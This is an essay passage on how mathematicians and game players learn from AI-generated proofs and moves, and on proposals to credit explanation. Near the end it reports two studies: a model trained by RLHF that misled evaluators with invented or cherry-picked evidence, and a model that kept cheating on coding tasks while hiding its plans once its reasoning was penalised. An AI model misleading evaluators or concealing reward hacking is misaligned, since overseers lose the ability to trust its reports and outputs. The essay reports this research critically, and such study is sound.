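Chess and Go players have had longer to learn from answers that came without reasons. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, chose moves that even the best players found strange. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people could learn from it.

Researchers looked in AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns that might represent ideas about chess. To find ideas that someone else could learn, they trained a weaker version of the program on examples of each pattern and kept the patterns that improved its play. They also looked for patterns typical of AlphaZero's games but not of human ones. They gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on these patterns. The grandmasters tried some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new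 puzzles based on the same patterns.

All four did better on the new puzzles. They had been given no verbal explanation of the ideas, so they had to work out from the examples what the positions had in common. They could apply what they had learned to positions they had not seen, which is the standard that separated Ben from Ada. But the experiment involved only four people, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or chance.

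Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. In 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each move with the alternatives, generating 58 billion hypothetical game patterns, or about 10,000 per move.

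The quality of professionals' moves had changed little for decades, but it improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves were now more likely to be good. Memorisation alone can't easily explain this, though copying must account for some of it. A program also judged the quality of the moves, so players who imitated programs would tend to score higher.

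In a related 2021 paper, Shin and two colleagues reported that players improved when they got programs that showed not only the AI's moves but also the continuations it had analyzed and how it rated them. Seeing AlphaGo's moves alone had not been enough. With the programs, players could try the moves they would have made and see how the AI would respond. Readers of most of OpenAI's October proofs can't do this, because the company did not publish the failed attempts.

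Games are an easy case in other ways. Professionals earn their living by winning, so they have good reason to study a stronger player. They also find out quickly whether they have learned anything. A mathematician who thinks she has grasped a machine's proof may wait years for a problem that tests her understanding, and her career may not depend on the result.

### Why some answers are easier to digest

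The length of a proof matters less than one might expect. Within days, Sernau's group rewrote the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof as a readable edition of about 300,000, so most of the original length had nothing to do with the ideas. A long proof discourages readers, but AI can now do much of the work of shortening it.

How close the ideas are to what people already know matters more. The quasi-Riemann proof used techniques that Radziwiłł and Dunn had developed, and the Sendov proof used tools that many undergraduates encounter. The full Riemann proof draws on several specialities. Alpöge himself has written that he has little mastery of one of them, the theory of automorphic forms on larger groups. Few people know all of these subjects, so several people will probably have to share the work.

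That requires enough willing experts. When Vakil posted Masullo's manuscript on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, about ninety people and their AI agents formalised it. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis. They did all this within ten days, for a proof that turned out not to work. Most theorems, even those with correct proofs, could never attract that many readers.

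Credit affects how many of those experts come forward. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving good explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have received. Until that happens, people have the strongest reason to digest famous results, where an explanation will attract attention anyway, or results they can quickly extend into a theorem of their own.

AI has helped with nearly every digestion described here. Tao worked partly with ChatGPT and partly with pen and paper, and Rubinstein directed three AI systems. This help probably explains much of the speed, and it suggests that AI can help people digest proofs as well as add to the pile of undigested ones. But people still have to check an AI-written explanation, even when the theorem is certain. Tao's digestion is more convincing than an untested guide because he got something new out of the argument.

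We cannot tell how much each of these factors contributes. Sendov's conjecture had a short proof, familiar ideas, a willing expert and good AI tools all at once, while the Riemann proof had fame and AI tools but was long and unfamiliar. Separating the factors would require comparing many ordinary results, including those nobody has tried to explain.

### How many of the October results people have digested

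The examples so far are a biased sample. They include some of the most famous problems in mathematics and computer science, and people rarely write about the proofs they tried to digest and gave up on.

OpenAI's October release is a better place to look because it has a fixed number of results, covering 372 open problems. The digestion of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is well documented, and Tao's sketch about Siegel zeros adds a second, closely related result. Those two are about 0.5% of the total. Specialists may well have understood many others without announcing it, especially where a proof was short or a counterexample was easy to check, but even twenty digested results would be only about 5%.

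Other evidence suggests that the true share was low, at least in October. Quanta Magazine presented the quasi-Riemann proof as an exception among recent AI proofs because experts had unpacked it. Five days later, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) were still recruiting reviewers in *oai-math-revised* for a community project to improve OpenAI's papers, which they said were sometimes hard to understand and missing citations. OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations in future releases, which would reduce this work for volunteers.

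Working through the backlog is feasible. If each of the 372 results took one expert a week, roughly what Tao spent on Sendov's conjecture, the whole release would take about seven person-years. At a month each, it would take about 31, which is still small for a profession with many thousands of researchers. The difficulty is finding the right few people for each result and giving them a reason to spend the time.

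Recovering understanding gets harder if such releases become frequent. Between 3 July and 12 August 2026, Tao posted digestions of four recent results. They covered Sendov's conjecture, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and constructions for the unit-distance problem (how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart), and partially covered a counterexample to the HRT conjecture. At that rate, he would need more than ten years to get through the October release alone.

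## Rewarding explanation instead of answers

Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, spent about half his working time for about five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce their fields to other mathematicians. Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, quotes Gowers as saying that medallists feel freer to take on such work, and that he probably would not have been offered it without the medal. A junior mathematician who spent a month explaining one of OpenAI's October proofs would not have the security of a medal.

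Several proposals would give scientists more credit for explaining. Under each, someone would judge their understanding by something observable, such as a talk or a text. This creates a new proxy, which people may learn to satisfy without understanding any more than before.

### A talk before publication

Tao suggests that a result should not be published unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He adds that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Anyone can supply the explanation this second standard requires, not only the authors. Alpöge could not have met the first standard when he released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that he wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. If other number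 theorists learn to explain the whole proof before he does, it will meet the second standard but still not the first. The second standard matters more for what the field understands, but the first gives authors a reason to explain their results themselves.

Editors and referees would presumably be the judges. They may need such a rule because they can now learn less about an author from a paper. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) describes how one of the two mathematicians gave a journal a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent author in September 2026. He came to suspect that AI had generated all of it. The paper disclosed AI's help too vaguely for him to tell how much the author had done or understood.

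The rule would encourage authors to study their own results, as intended, but also to rehearse their talks. An author could memorize an AI-written script, much as Ada could memorize Ben's reasoning, so the questions after a talk are better evidence of understanding than the talk itself. Recorded talks, which have begun to earn credit of their own, lack this evidence. *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed journal announced on Tao's blog What's new, publishes videos of talks. Its referees can judge whether a talk is clear, but they cannot interrupt it with questions.

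The quality of a talk also depends on things that have little to do with understanding. A gifted speaker can make shallow knowledge sound deep, and someone lecturing in her third language may understand far more than she can convey. A committee that selected for good talks would therefore get the regressional Goodhart effect even if nobody tried to deceive it.

### Moving credit away from first proofs

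Tao also wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to solve a problem, and more for exposition, refereeing and canonicalisation. He does not set out a full programme, and each of these activities would need its own judges.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, separates five things that referees do. They check whether a proof is correct, whether it proves what the paper says it does, whether the result matters, and whether others can understand and use it, and they indirectly decide who gets credit. Lean can take over the first task and part of the second, so referees could spend more time on whether readers will understand the paper. But if universities rewarded the number of reports, referees would have a reason to write many short ones or let AI write them. Editors are best placed to judge refereeing, since they read the reports.

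Journals could also save referees' time by using AI filters. Tao imagines these flagging papers for poor verification, missing attribution or incoherent exposition, but he insists that passing a filter is no substitute for acceptance by other mathematicians. You and colleagues cite a trial that supports his caution. In 2024, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested an AI assistant that helped authors comply with a submission checklist. Compliance improved, but authors could fool the assistant with made-up justifications.

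Canonicalisation is harder to fake because the people who decide it write textbooks and maintain libraries, and they have to keep working with any bad definition they adopt. But their decision can take decades, and a researcher on a three-year contract needs credit before the contract ends.

### Credit for motivated explanations

Sanderson wants novel and compelling "motivated explanations" to earn about as much academic credit as new proofs of open problems have earned. He uses the term for any work whose main aim is to answer "how would you think of that?", including work that only specialists can follow.

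A proof can begin with a definition that seems to come from nowhere, but a motivated explanation must first show the reader the problem that the definition solves. The author may start with a wrong idea, show where it fails, and repair it. She should also explain why the theorem was worth stating and how people use it. Sanderson likes what the scientist Michael Nielsen calls discovery fiction, which tells how someone could have found an idea through a series of such failures and repairs.

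The theorem about sums of two squares shows the difference. The algebraic proof adds and subtracts 2abcd, and the reader can't see why. A motivated explanation might begin by trying to factorise a² + b². This fails with ordinary whole numbers, so the author allows a square root of −1, and the expression factorises as (a + bi)(a − bi). The reader is then introduced to the Gaussian integers as the solution to a problem they have already met.

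Other mathematicians would judge these explanations by asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from. Sanderson thinks this is close enough to a yes-or-no question for practical purposes, though he accepts that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations." This is a higher standard than whether a text is pleasant to read.

Rewarding explanation would also encourage persuasive stories, because a skilled writer can make a step look inevitable when it was a lucky guess or had a different reason behind it. Such a story does little harm if it helps readers find the next idea, even if nobody ever thought that way, but it does more harm if it would justify a false step just as easily. Rewarding novelty could also start a race to publish the first explanation of each famous proof, which a company with enough computing power might win, as Math, Inc. did with the formalisation of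 sphere packing.

Journals already judge more than correctness, so the proposal is a smaller change than it may seem. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) recalls long discussions with journals about two of his own papers, though nobody questioned the proofs. One discussion was about whether to separate the theory from its application, and the other was about whether to write the argument in terms of probability or differential equations.

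### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. Holmes and Naskręcki were in the working group that wrote it. The declaration counts understanding among the things mathematics produces and makes 23 recommendations, mostly on matters such as disclosure, attribution and authors' rights.

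A few of the Declaration's recommendations bear more directly on understanding. Professional organisations and funders should hold AI-assisted results to standards that address the tools' risks. These standards "might include requiring human descriptions of central arguments". They should also insist that results appear in peer-reviewed venues, because press releases and blog posts cannot replace scrutiny by other mathematicians. When they fund collaborations with industry, they should consider whether a project fits the Declaration's values. Individual mathematicians should make their papers easier to review and consider whether preserving those values is worth a delay in getting results.

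Journals, societies and funders would do the judging, and they could check compliance most easily. Two months after the Declaration appeared, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-open problems. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Collas observes that the company supplied Lean certificates and manuscripts prepared with human help, and declined to claim human authorship, in line with the Declaration. But the manuscripts named none of the people who had helped, so a reader had nobody to write to. Collas concludes that OpenAI met the letter of the standard but missed its point. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman argues that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. That seems right about the rules on authorship and disclosure, but less so about the request for human descriptions.

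In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, Boldt (2026) goes further and would require human-written explanations of all results obtained with language models. He would also require a formal proof and the exact prompts, so that others could learn how people found the result. OpenAI had published the whole two-page prompt for its July 2026 proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks. In the prompt, OpenAI told several agents to try different approaches independently and others to look for mistakes in their work.

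A rule that a human must write the explanation is hard to enforce because editors cannot easily tell who wrote a text. Authorship is also an uncertain sign of understanding. Hadari and Koberda point out that a person can write a paper by mechanical calculation with little thought for what it means, and that a person can study an AI-generated result deeply and explain it well.

### When explanation becomes the target

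If these reforms succeed, universities will start to hire people for clear exposition, and the easiest thing to judge about exposition is how smoothly it reads. A referee who scored papers for readability would probably prefer the over-polished proofs that Tao warns about, which make the hard steps look as routine as the rest, even if a student would learn more from a rougher proof.

Bourgain's papers, from which Tao learned so much, would have done badly on such a score. Tao was an exceptional reader, and others may have given up on the same papers, so the example has limits. Rewarding visible struggle would not help either, because an AI system can generate an apologetic remark or a false start as easily as a smooth paragraph, even where nothing was difficult.

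A text can also become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a model with a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve of, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge its answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. The training did not make the model better at either task, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had trained it to mislead, the model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence.

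In a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote its plan to do so in its reasoning. When the team penalised reasoning that revealed such plans, the model eventually learned to keep cheating without mentioning it, so the penalty improved how the reasoning read more than how the model behaved.

These experiments probably exaggerate how easily an author could fool a referee, who has weeks instead of minutes and can ask questions. Authors also get far less practice at persuading referees than a model gets during training. But an author who asks such a model to write the explanation benefits from that practice, perhaps without knowing it. A Lean proof would not protect readers, because a theorem can be certain while the written argument for it is wrong, as Bastounis and colleagues showed. Combining approval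 with a separate check on correctness works better, as it did in the legibility experiment by Kirchner and colleagues.

### Tests that are harder to fake

A teacher learns more about Ada's understanding by doubling the car's speed in the problem than by asking her to recite the solution again. Similarly, after a talk on the Riemann proof, someone could ask what would happen if the chains of theta lifts were much shorter. The speaker cannot prepare for every such question, and a few are often enough to test whether they understand the proof. Suppose someone who has memorised a talk can answer one changed question in five, and someone who understands it can answer four in five. If both must get at least two out of three right, the first will pass about 10% of the time and the second about 90%.

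The test works because nobody knows the questions in advance. If examiners reuse them, speakers will memorize the answers, as pupils do with past exam papers. Speakers also have to answer without AI, or the test will measure the AI instead of the speaker. And somebody has to think of good questions, which hiring committees seldom can. They could ask outside experts, but this would take more time, which is already scarce.

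Another test is to ask an author where her method stops working. One lemma in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper needs four extra derivatives, and its Lean counterpart needs five. An author who had only checked that four is enough would not know whether three would do. Someone who understands the argument can say that three is too few for it, because the terms of the sum over pairs of whole numbers would then shrink only like the inverse square of the frequency, and the sum would grow without limit.

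Lehalle proposes that authors break a proof into its main steps, list the assumptions each step uses, and identify weak and strong links. A weak link is a step that prevents the result from being stronger, and a strong link is one that people could reuse elsewhere. These labels are predictions that other researchers can test. If someone improves the supposed weak link and the theorem gets no better, the author misjudged the proof. An AI prover that can settle a variation of a lemma in an afternoon could make such tests much faster. Authors might respond by declaring only links they had already tested, but they would learn something about the proof by testing them.

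Writing a formal proof can also expose gaps in an author's understanding. Fukui believed he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted it and advised him to formalise the argument in Lean. His 60-page manuscript had relied on certain polynomials not being squares, but the argument needed the stronger claim that their values are never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, yet it equals 1, a square number, when t is 0. Lean required him to write down the missing claim as a separate assumption. He then saw that he had never proved it, although Lean had not flagged the mistake. A few months earlier, he might have given a fluent talk on the manuscript without noticing the gap.

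Reuse by other researchers is probably the most convincing evidence that an explanation has worked, since they adopted the idea because it helped them. But reuse is slow, and a count of it would be easy to inflate, because AI can now write both first proofs and follow-up papers. Instead of counting, a committee could ask a later author which idea she took from the explanation and what she did differently because of it. Collas objects that even a count of the people who had understood an idea would measure only how far it had spread, not the understanding itself. But universities still have to choose whom to hire, and for that they need evidence of understanding more than an exact measure of it.

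### The cost of holding back correct results

A rule against publishing unexplained results could delay the explanations it is meant to encourage. People began writing guides to the Riemann proof within days because Alpöge had released the code. Fukui reports that three days after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed an open online collaboration to produce one that people could read. If Alpöge had waited until he could give an expert-level talk, none of this work could have started. Others might have spent the time trying to prove a theorem that he already knew to be true.

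The harm would be greater still for a result that people could use at once. A counterexample can save someone years of work on a false conjecture, even if nobody knows how its discoverer found it. In medicine, people could die, as they did in Semmelweis's Vienna.

Tao's rule need not have these effects if it applies only to journals. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, notes that publication used to announce a result, identify who had contributed to it, and demonstrate that they understood it, all at once. Mathematicians could now separate these functions. *Palomar*, also announced on What's new, is a registry of results verified in Lean, meant to make it clearer which claims a piece of code proves. A registry could record a theorem as soon as someone proves it, and a journal could publish the proof once someone can explain it. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré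 conjecture took a similar route in the 2000s. He posted it online and never submitted it to a journal, and other mathematicians spent years writing the detailed accounts that led people to accept it.

*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) would also reserve authorship for people who understand a result well enough to explain, defend and correct it. The person who ran the tool could then get credit for finding the proof without being the author of its explanation.

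Another objection is that these requirements are unfair, since nobody asks as much of mathematicians who work by hand. Boldt replies that people who obtain results from language models have done substantially less work, and that journals need protection from a flood of quickly generated papers. The second reason is stronger, because the effort behind a theorem does not affect how useful it is to others. A journal could also answer the objection by asking every author for an explanation, however they found the proof.

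It is less clear whom the rule would influence. Gamburd thinks mathematicians have real power over AI companies, because the companies want them to accept their results as mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, for example, pays its million-dollar prizes only for solutions that have appeared in a suitable outlet and won general acceptance over two years. But OpenAI disclaimed the prize for its Navier–Stokes proof and got worldwide attention without publishing it in a journal. The rule would have much more influence on a doctoral student who needs two published papers to get a job. If she has a verified proof that she cannot yet explain, she might reasonably decide to work on something easier.

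She would have less reason to do so if universities gave some credit for the registered theorem and more for the later explanation, whoever wrote it. The registry could also list the theorems that nobody has explained yet, to help people find one to work on.
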